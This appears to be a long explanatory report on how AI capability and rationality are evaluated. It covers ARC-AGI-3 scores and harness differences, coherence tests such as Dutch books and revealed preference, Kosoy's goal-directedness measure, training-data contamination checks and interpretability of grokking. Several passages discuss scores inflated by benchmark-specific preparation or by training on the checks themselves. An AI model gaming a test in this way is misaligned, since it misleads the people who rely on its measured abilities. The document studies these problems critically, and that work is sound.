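The example with 100 actions can't occur in an official test. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the model in the example would stop after 50 actions and score nothing. A model therefore earns at least about 4 per cent on any level it completes.

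Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and fails the fourth gets 6/15, or 40 per cent. So does an agent that finishes all five levels but takes about 58 per cent more actions than people. The first agent has reached the limit of what it can work out, while the second understands the game but explores inefficiently.

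The formula resembles Chollet's definition because it rewards agents that learn from little experience, but it counts only the experience gained inside the game. It doesn't count thinking between moves or anything the model learned before the first move. *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a standardized way to compare people and machines. The measure standardizes the count of moves, but it relies on the novelty of the games to control for differences in preparation.

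### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

These are the main results on the semi-private games in 2026:

| Month | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official set-up | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first score is close to zero. A model could earn it by matching people on the first level of four games and failing everywhere else. The Foundation originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten human players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at release was 0.37 per cent under that baseline.

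Later models didn't improve at once. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, and Opus 5 nearly quadrupled that record. ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers hadn't seen a model do in these games before.

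Both September results come from the same model but use different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This is a little like playing with a notebook but no memory of your earlier thoughts. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, in a form the examiner can't read, and condenses the record when a game gets long. It therefore tests the model together with the memory system its developer provides.

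ARC Prize also varied *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More thinking raised the score with the Standard harness. It also lowered the cost, from \$48,090 at medium effort to \$26,098 at maximum, because the model needed fewer moves. More thinking made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been Astra's memory rather than its ability to work out the rules.

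OpenAI had raised this problem in July, when the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Chollet replied that a harness may use general settings available to every customer, but must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

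That distinction seems right. A customer who uses a model with its normal memory wants to know how it performs that way, and nobody would test a person by making her forget her reasoning after each move. But the 99.9 per cent can't be compared with scores obtained under different conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

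A custom-made harness can supply a human-designed strategy that gives a model an almost perfect score on one game without making it any better at another. Researchers hired by the Foundation built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the full public set, most of which they hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 per cent on another. The Foundation takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over from seen to unseen games. The evidence is less clear because the game on which the harness succeeded isn't one of the three that the paper lists as its targets.

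### Comparing public and hidden games

On Kaggle, the gap between public and private scores measures adaptation because the data are split at random. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 can't be interpreted this way because its designers deliberately made the public games easier. In the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. Some of this 5.5-point difference may come from practice on the public games, but we can't determine how much from the two scores.

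For the same reason, OpenAI's score of 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show that the model had overtaken Opus 5, although headlines suggested it had. That score comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.16 per cent comes from the harder semi-private set. The two tests also used different harnesses.

The Foundation could have learned more about how much practice helped by splitting each set of games at random and publishing half, but then developers could have practised on games just like the hidden ones. Making the hidden games deliberately different makes practice on the public games less useful, but it also makes the effect of that practice harder to measure.

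### Why ARC Prize does not call the result general intelligence

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its target for beating ARC-AGI-3 was much narrower. A system had to match human action efficiency on games it had not seen before. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, has met that target on the semi-private games. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization.

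ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. The games have a tightly limited format, rules that never involve chance, and a definite goal each. Few jobs are like that, since an office worker may have to decide which of several goals matters most, or deal with colleagues who change their minds.

The score also measures only efficiency in actions and leaves out the cost of running and training the model. Astra's best run cost \$18,817 for 55 games, or about \$340 per game. The human testers received \$115 to \$140 for a session of about nine games, plus \$5 for each game they solved. Training the model cost far more than the run. These costs don't undermine the result, but they limit how far it supports a claim about efficiency in Chollet's broader sense, which includes preparation.

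### What a set of games can sample

A score of 99.9 per cent means that Astra finished all 55 games, since missing even the last level of one would have lowered the score by more than a tenth of a point. If the games were a random sample from a larger class, the examiner could claim with 95 per cent confidence that Astra would finish at least about 95 per cent of the games in that class. For an average score such as 62.7 per cent, the general formula gives a margin of about 18 points.

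But there is no such class to sample from. The collection contains only games that a small studio thought of, could build with its own software and kept after testing them on people. The rule that two games mustn't share too much of their solution makes the collection more varied, but it doesn't add kinds of problem that none of the designers thought of. The studio also removed games that fewer than two in ten people could finish. That helps show whether machines can learn what people learn easily, but the remaining games aren't a fair sample of unfamiliar problems in general.

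A new test format is most informative before developers have studied it. Armstrong wanted the examiner to choose tasks without announcing them, but the Foundation had to publish examples so that people could understand the test and build systems for it. It released the first three games in July 2025, eight months before the full benchmark. Its rules exclude, as far as possible, systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but an examiner who can only use a model through its provider's servers can't check whether the developer trained it on thousands of similar games.

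Opus 5 may illustrate the problem. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and hasn't explained its improvement on that test. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, its output gave the hidden rules before it made a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

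A player who knows the rules before her first move can't have learned them from the game. That observation is good evidence that Opus 5 already had relevant knowledge. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, though Witness can't identify what Anthropic used. Opus 5 could also have acquired the knowledge from ordinary text about puzzle games, and two games can't establish a general pattern. A fairer test would compare several models on games that new authors design after the models' release, with both familiar and unfamiliar mechanics.

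Such checks are expensive to repeat. The Foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidates to obtain 135 games, and a model achieved an almost perfect score on the semi-private set less than six months after release. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. These would have no fixed goal for developers to practise towards, but they would also be harder to score, because counting moves is useful only when the examiner knows what a win is.

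## Testing rationality by the consistency of beliefs and choices

Many everyday decisions have no answer key. An examiner may not know the true chance of rain tomorrow, or how much an agent ought to like oranges, but she can still check whether the agent's answers are consistent with one another.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing language models by the consistency of their beliefs and choices. The method relies on *representation theorems*, which prove that an agent's answers obey certain rules if and only if some set of beliefs or goals would explain them. A computer can generate the questions and check whether the answers obey the rules, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

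### A sure loss from two forecasts

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. If it is willing to bet at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it doesn't. An opponent can sell it both tickets for \$1.10, and since exactly one will pay out, the agent loses 10 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

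Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against an agent's stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution could contain all of them. Andrews uses the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty. Let $p_i$ be the probability the agent gives to event $i$, and let $b_i$ be the opponent's stake on that event, which is negative if the opponent sells the ticket. The penalty is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1 in size:

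$$L(p) = \max_{b}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the ways things could turn out, and $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the opponent does best by selling half a ticket of each kind:

| Weather | Profit on rain ticket | Profit on dry ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
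| Rain | −0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.20 | −0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dry | −0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.30 | −0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25 | 0.05 |

Any other division of the stakes would earn less in one kind of weather, so the penalty is 0.05 per unit staked.

The same method works for larger groups of related events. For any events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's answers systematically broke identities of this kind, in much the same pattern as people's do. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial violations even in models that reason at length. In their tests, consistency also predicted the accuracy of a model's forecasts.

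Coherence is useful evidence of rationality, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. An agent could settle on one detailed story about tomorrow and give probability 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else. No Dutch book would exist against this agent, even if the whole story were wrong.

### Purchases that some goal explains

Andrews's second test uses *revealed preference*, an idea from economics. If an agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket would have left money over, the agent strictly prefers the first, assuming that it always wants more.

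Suppose an agent spends \$8 on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Apple | Orange | Purchase | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | \$1 | \$2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | \$7 |
| Tuesday | \$2 | \$1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | \$7 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a dollar left over, so it must prefer Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, its purchase on Tuesday shows that it prefers Tuesday's basket, and no stable preference for fruit can explain both purchases.

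The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If a chain of comparisons ranks basket $x$ at least as high as basket $y$, the agent must never have bought $y$ when $x$ was cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if the agent could have been maximizing some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every basket. If such a function exists, there is always one that rises with the quantity of each good and has no increasing returns.

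Economists measure how inconsistent an agent's choices are with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. They count a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a share $e$ of what the agent spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. Here the other basket cost 7/8 of the budget on both days, so the index is 0.875. According to *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), an agent with index $e$ chooses as if it had only a fraction $e$ of its income.

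The index can equal 1 despite a violation if another basket cost exactly as much as the agent spent. Andrews proves that this almost never happens when the examiner draws prices at random and the agent spends its whole budget. The index also depends on which budgets the examiner offers. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which the index rises while a consumer's preferences become less stable.

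### Bets that share one set of beliefs

An agent could pass both tests and still bet in ways unrelated to its beliefs. The third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one probability distribution and one utility function for money explain all of an agent's bets. The utility function must be *concave*, meaning that an extra dollar is worth no more to the agent when the agent is richer.

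Suppose each rain ticket pays \$1 if it rains and each dry ticket pays \$1 if it doesn't:

| Budget | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$8 | \$2 | \$1 | 3 rain, 2 dry |
| \$40 | \$1 | \$2 | 10 rain, 15 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets with \$8. But no single belief about the chance of rain fits both purchases. The first gives the agent more money in the rain than in the dry, although rain tickets cost twice as much, which makes sense only if the agent thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second makes sense only if the agent thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

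Echenique and Saito's condition extends this reasoning to any number of bets and outcomes. Andrews again measures how far an agent is from meeting it, this time by ignoring small differences between payouts. In the example, the contradiction disappears only if the examiner ignores the differences between 2 and 3 and between 10 and 15. In each pair, the smaller number is two-thirds of the larger, so the index is 2/3 and the penalty is 1/3. Andrews knows of no study that has applied a test of this kind to language models.

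### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the second test to GPT-3.5. (They are not the Chen and colleagues of the *Nature* dispute.) In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans, whom they divided between the original format and two variations. These are the average index values:

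| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. Its consistency fell sharply when the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", although the affordable baskets were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick from eleven options. People's consistency dropped in some of these conditions too, but not as much.

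A high index means little if almost any behaviour would earn one. To check this, Chen and colleagues simulated shoppers who chose at random, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports a similar check on a test for people, in which 25,000 random shoppers had an average index of only 0.60. These tests can therefore easily distinguish a consistent agent from a random one.

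Consistency tests are much worse at telling a thoughtful agent from one that follows a fixed rule. An agent that always spends half its money on each good gets a consistency index of 1 at any prices without having to consider what it wants, because its choices happen to maximize the product of the two quantities.

GPT-3.5 may have followed a rule only slightly more complicated. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to its choices, with one parameter for the weight on the first good and another for how readily the model switched to the cheaper good. Both parameters were close to one half in all four versions. An agent with both parameters at exactly one half divides its points between the goods in proportion to how much of each a point buys. If one point buys 2 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, it spends two-thirds of its points on meat. A model could do this by copying the ratio of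 the two numbers in the prompt.

The study doesn't test this explanation, but it would be consistent with the drop in scores after the prices were reworded, since the larger number then belonged to the more expensive good. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have fallen back on familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unusual. Either way, the high scores didn't show a general ability to compare prices.

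Even a very simple animal can do well on this kind of test. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm, which has 302 neurons, chooses its food as if it were maximizing utility. Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to be harder to pass. Such tests would be easy to run on a language model, which can answer thousands of questions.

### Reasoning models and the axioms of choice

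More recent evidence comes from Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, who tested several language models on the four axioms of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer as a failure.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers asked about all three pairs.
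- *Continuity*: some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a middling one. The model chose between a sure \$20 and a gamble on \$30 or \$10. As the chance of \$30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, its preference should have switched only once.
- *Independence*: adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options doesn't change which is better.

Across model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. The detailed experiments used small models, with about four to eight billion parameters, so they are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than about the performance of state-of-the-art models.

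Some of these tests measure more than coherence. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. The gamble on \$30 is then the right choice when its chance exceeds 50 per cent, and the sure \$20 is right when the chance is lower. A model can therefore pass by calculating averages correctly, whether or not it has stable preferences of its own.

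Another part of the study shows that a coherence score is of little use for predicting what an agent will do. When the researchers told a model to act as if it felt mild fear, it never chose to gamble, even when the gamble was worth more on average. Yet emotional prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, so an agent that avoids all gambles can be nearly as coherent as one that weighs them carefully.

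A violation can also be hard to interpret. Most of the models strongly preferred betting on an urn with equal numbers of balls in two colours to betting on an urn with an unknown mixture. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and it can conflict with expected utility theory. Andrews notes, however, that some people consider it desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. In the version Tak and colleagues describe, the winning colour was always red, so a model that believed the unknown urn contained few red balls could consistently make the same choice. To rule this out, the examiner would have to offer a bet on the other colour as well.

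Ku and colleagues add that a model may have the underlying ability but still fail because of how a question is phrased. Andrews would test this by describing the same problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers as violations.

### What a perfect result leaves open

If 25 purchases satisfy GARP, at least one utility function fits them all, so no further analysis of those purchases can show that the agent wasn't maximizing one. In this sense Andrews's tests are exhaustive, while most benchmarks check only a few selected properties. But a 26th purchase can contradict the first 25. An agent could shop consistently at the tested prices and randomly at all others, just as $\pi'$ solves the test mazes and stands still everywhere else.

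Random sampling also helps here, because the examiner can treat a batch of 25 purchases at random prices as one task. If the agent passes 100 batches, the same upper limit of about 3 per cent applies to its failure rate as for 100 solved mazes. This tests consistency only within a batch, so the agent could prefer apples in one batch and oranges in the next. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch, since a retiree and a student may reasonably want different things.

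A larger problem is that an agent can choose consistently and still choose badly. Suppose two assets each pay \$1 per unit, in different but equally likely states of the world, and an agent always puts all its money into the first. Its choices satisfy GARP because they match those of someone who cares only about that asset. But if the first asset costs \$2 per unit and the second \$1, an agent with \$8 gets an even chance of \$4 when it could have had an even chance of \$8.

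*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* describes a stricter version of the test that would catch this. It accepts only utility functions that respect *stochastic dominance*, meaning that they never rate one gamble below another if the first is at least as likely to reach any given amount. The stricter test detects more because the examiner adds the information that the two states are equally likely. To measure everything the agent loses by its choices, as Qian and colleagues do, the examiner would need to know the true value of every action.

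Andrews proposes using the penalties to train models as well as to evaluate them. A system trained on the penalties alone could bring them to zero by splitting every budget in half and believing a single account of what will happen tomorrow. Andrews recognizes this problem and presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. He also warns that a perfectly coherent agent can have terrible beliefs and goals.

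There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found that it also did better on Paleka's consistency checks, which they had not targeted. We'd expect this, because true frequencies are always coherent. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since false probabilities can be coherent too. If developers start training on the checks, they may also weaken the link that Paleka found between consistency and accuracy, an instance of Goodhart's law.

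### Kosoy's charge for contrived goals

The fruit shopper on Monday and Tuesday looked irrational only because we assumed that it wanted fruit. If its goal was to buy exactly those baskets on those days, it succeeded. If anything can count as a goal, every policy, including standing still in a maze, is optimal for some goal.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define goal-directed intelligence from behaviour alone without this consequence. Her definition penalizes complexity in the goal and beliefs used to explain the agent's behaviour. An explanation counts as evidence of intelligence only if it is much simpler than any policy that does equally well.

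Let $U$ be a possible goal and $\zeta$ the agent's possible beliefs about its environment. The complexity $C$ of a goal or policy combines the length of a program for it with the time and memory it needs. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some $U$ and $\zeta$, every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by those standards satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + C(U) + g$$

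The first term on the right penalises the beliefs according to how far they depart from a starting point $\zeta_0$ that favours simple environments.

Suppose the goal takes 300 units to describe, the beliefs take 200, and the simplest policy that does as well as the agent takes 900. Then $g$ is $900 - 300 - 200 = 400$. If we instead explain the agent by the goal of doing exactly what it does, that goal takes about as many units to describe as the agent itself, so $g$ is about zero.

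This approach also handles an agent fitted to 100 mazes. We could explain its behaviour by supposing it believes the world contains only those mazes, but specifying which 100 takes about 2,400 bits. A short search program would do just as well in that world, so the explanation doesn't count as evidence of intelligence. Kosoy also argues that changing the reference machine shifts $g$ by at most a constant but can completely change the Legg–Hutter score.

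Kosoy's definition doesn't give the examiner a usable test. It applies to a complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations nobody has tried, and it requires a comparison with every simpler policy. She lists the difficulty of calculating $g$, even from the agent's program, as an open problem. She has also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has well-defined beliefs and goals, but she suspects her formal version of the conjecture is false.

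### Questionnaires and coaching

Psychologists usually avoid the problem of contrived goals by choosing tasks for which they think they know the right answer. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembles many of these tasks into a benchmark for language models. The benchmark covers psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour, and includes logic problems, tests for well-known biases and games in which copies of a model play each other.

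The stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, did better than people on many of the reasoning and bias tasks. In game theory, most models did worse than people, and only text-bison beat the human score (0.78 to 0.72). These models are now several generations old, so the comparison with people is out of date.

The design has weaknesses that newer models wouldn't fix. Several scores come from questionnaires in which models describe themselves. All the models rated their decision-making style as more rational than people rate theirs, but these self-descriptions are poor evidence of how a model decides. The scoring also assumes particular standards of rationality. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, a model that always cooperates loses points because the equilibrium is to betray the other player. In the version without an end, it gains points because the benchmark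 rewards joint success.

Stanovich's *Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking* (CART) is the best-known attempt at a single test of human rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe it as a counterpart to the IQ test. It covers reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, susceptibility to framing and overconfidence, and knowledge and beliefs that help or hinder good decisions, such as financial literacy or belief in conspiracy theories. Some parts check consistency, for example by describing the same choice in two ways, but most have an answer key.

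Stanovich's distinction between rationality and intelligence is hard to maintain in practice because many of the problems require arithmetic. A 2022 study by Erceg and colleagues, one of the sources for Zhou and colleagues' tasks, found only weak evidence that performance on different bias tasks reflects a common rationality factor. Skill with numbers and open-minded thinking explained most of that factor. A high total on such tests may therefore reflect several abilities that don't always occur together.

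Whether coaching undermines a test like this depends on what the coach teaches. In one classic problem, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. A pupil who learns to check her first answer has become more rational and deserves her higher score, but one who only memorizes "5 cents" has not. The examiner can tell them apart with new problems that look different but tempt people into the same kind of mistake.

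The bat-and-ball problem probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with explanations of why people get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such contamination could inflate scores on their benchmark.

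## Evidence from training records, internal inspection and proof

The most direct way to find out whether a language model has encountered the bat-and-ball problem before is to search its training data. Similarly, anyone who read the code of the two maze programs, rather than just their scores, would see that one searches for a route and the other looks it up. A neural network has no readable code of this kind, only numerical parameters, often billions of them, adjusted by training. An examiner can still study what the network was trained on, try to work out what the parameters do, or ask for a proof.

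### Searching the training data

Developers who search their training data for test questions, as the K2-Horizon team did, have to decide how many consecutive words must match to count. Suppose each five-by-five maze is written as a string of 40 symbols, each showing whether a wall separates two neighboring cells. A run of eight symbols has at most 256 forms, so almost any collection of practice mazes would share a run with every test maze. If all 40 symbols must match, the search misses a practice maze that differs from a test maze by one moved wall, even if the route to the exit is the same.

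Exact matching also misses mirror images. If a model had practised on the mirror image of every test maze, it would have seen all the answers with left and right turns swapped, but the records would almost certainly contain no exact match. Exact matching similarly misses paraphrases and translations of written questions. A developer might also train on text from another model that had trained on the test, and the questions may then not appear in the data.

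*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. OLMoTrace searches that data for verbatim matches with the model's output. Other methods estimate how the model's parameters would have changed if a training document had been given more or less weight. These estimates could reveal the influence of a paraphrase, but they are approximate and require a lot of computation for a large model.

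An outside examiner would need the data from every stage of training, including practice tasks and text from other models, as well as the developer's search results. She would also need a list of every version that the developers scored on the test, because the training data doesn't show whether they chose the version with the best score.

The examiner would then have to check that the records are genuine. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the fingerprint is older than the test questions, nobody can have added them to that dataset later. But the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model trained only on that dataset. To check this, the examiner could repeat parts of the training from saved intermediate versions of the model and compare the results, which requires access that commercial developers rarely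 give.

Even complete and genuine training records would rule out only some explanations of a high score. For example, an agent that solves mazes by following the left-hand wall can have training records that show nothing wrong.

### A network that stopped memorizing

Researchers who train a small network themselves have complete records of its training and can examine every parameter. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

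The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The training score was already perfect, so it did not reflect the improvement.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the parameters how the finished network adds:

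1. It places each number on a circle, like an hour hand. Adding 1 to the number turns the hand by $k/113$ of a full turn.
2. It combines the two positions, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the position of the sum.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ has the same position as the sum.
4. It does this on five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

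For inputs $a$ and $b$, the total score of answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are the weights of the five circles. One circle would leave little margin for error. When $k$ is 14, an answer that is 8 too high turns the hand by 112/113 of a full turn, so it lands almost on top of the right answer and scores 0.998 instead of 1. If all five circles have a weight of 1, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

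To test this explanation, the researchers altered the network. Its error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy didn't change.

They then removed the same five frequencies from earlier versions of the network. In versions from the first 1,400 passes, this made little difference to performance on the training pairs, so the network must have been getting them right in some other way. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, although the network's normal performance on both seen and unseen pairs hardly changed. The general method was forming alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only later, when a penalty on large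 parameters removed the memorized answers.

Inspection can therefore distinguish between the versions of the network from passes 1,400 and 14,000, which have the same training score. But the researchers knew which frequencies to remove only because they had already analysed the finished network. An examiner who had only the early version would have had a much harder task.

Two networks can also generalize by different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers solve this problem with an algorithm called "Clock" and others with one called "Pizza". If both networks answer all 12,769 pairs correctly, they add equally well regardless of which algorithm they use.

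### How far inspection reaches in larger models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. Methods have improved since. According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers could use *sparse autoencoders* to extract features from models with billions of parameters. These are additional networks that re-express a model's internal signals as combinations of simpler ones. Other researchers have traced parts of the computation behind particular behaviours in large language models.

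Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. The problems they list include features that change when researchers rerun the extraction from a different random starting point, and false confidence based on partial understanding. For a large model of 2026, an examiner may be able to show that a certain mechanism contributes to an answer. To show that no mechanism is a shortcut that will fail on other tasks, she would have to list them all, which she can't yet do.

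### Does a model that predicts orbits use Newton's laws?

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Newton explained those paths with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Because both theories predict orbits well, accurate orbit predictions aren't enough to tell which theory a model resembles, if either.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its predictions one step ahead had an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than predictions that each planet would stay where it was.

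Vafa and colleagues' *inductive bias probe* tests how a model extrapolates after a little training on a new task, without looking inside the model. They made 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on a solar system's Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A model that organizes orbits by their Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states. Their model often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

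They also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. The task was feasible, because a simple predictor that received the true state led to the correct law every time. The result is good evidence that the model wasn't using Newton's law. It doesn't show that the model follows five other laws, since a search for short formulas will return something even if the predictions follow no simple rule.

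Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello offer a clue about what such models learn instead. The moves they ranked highest were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training required.

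In a small test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor force predictions. The models were given a planet's coordinates and ten force values, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether these models, now more than a year old, could apply Newton's law when asked to.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting representations, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with added noise to make them less sensitive to small errors. They then measured how well they could read certain quantities from the networks' internal signals:

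| Positions the network could see | Variation explained: force | Variation explained: shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Last 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

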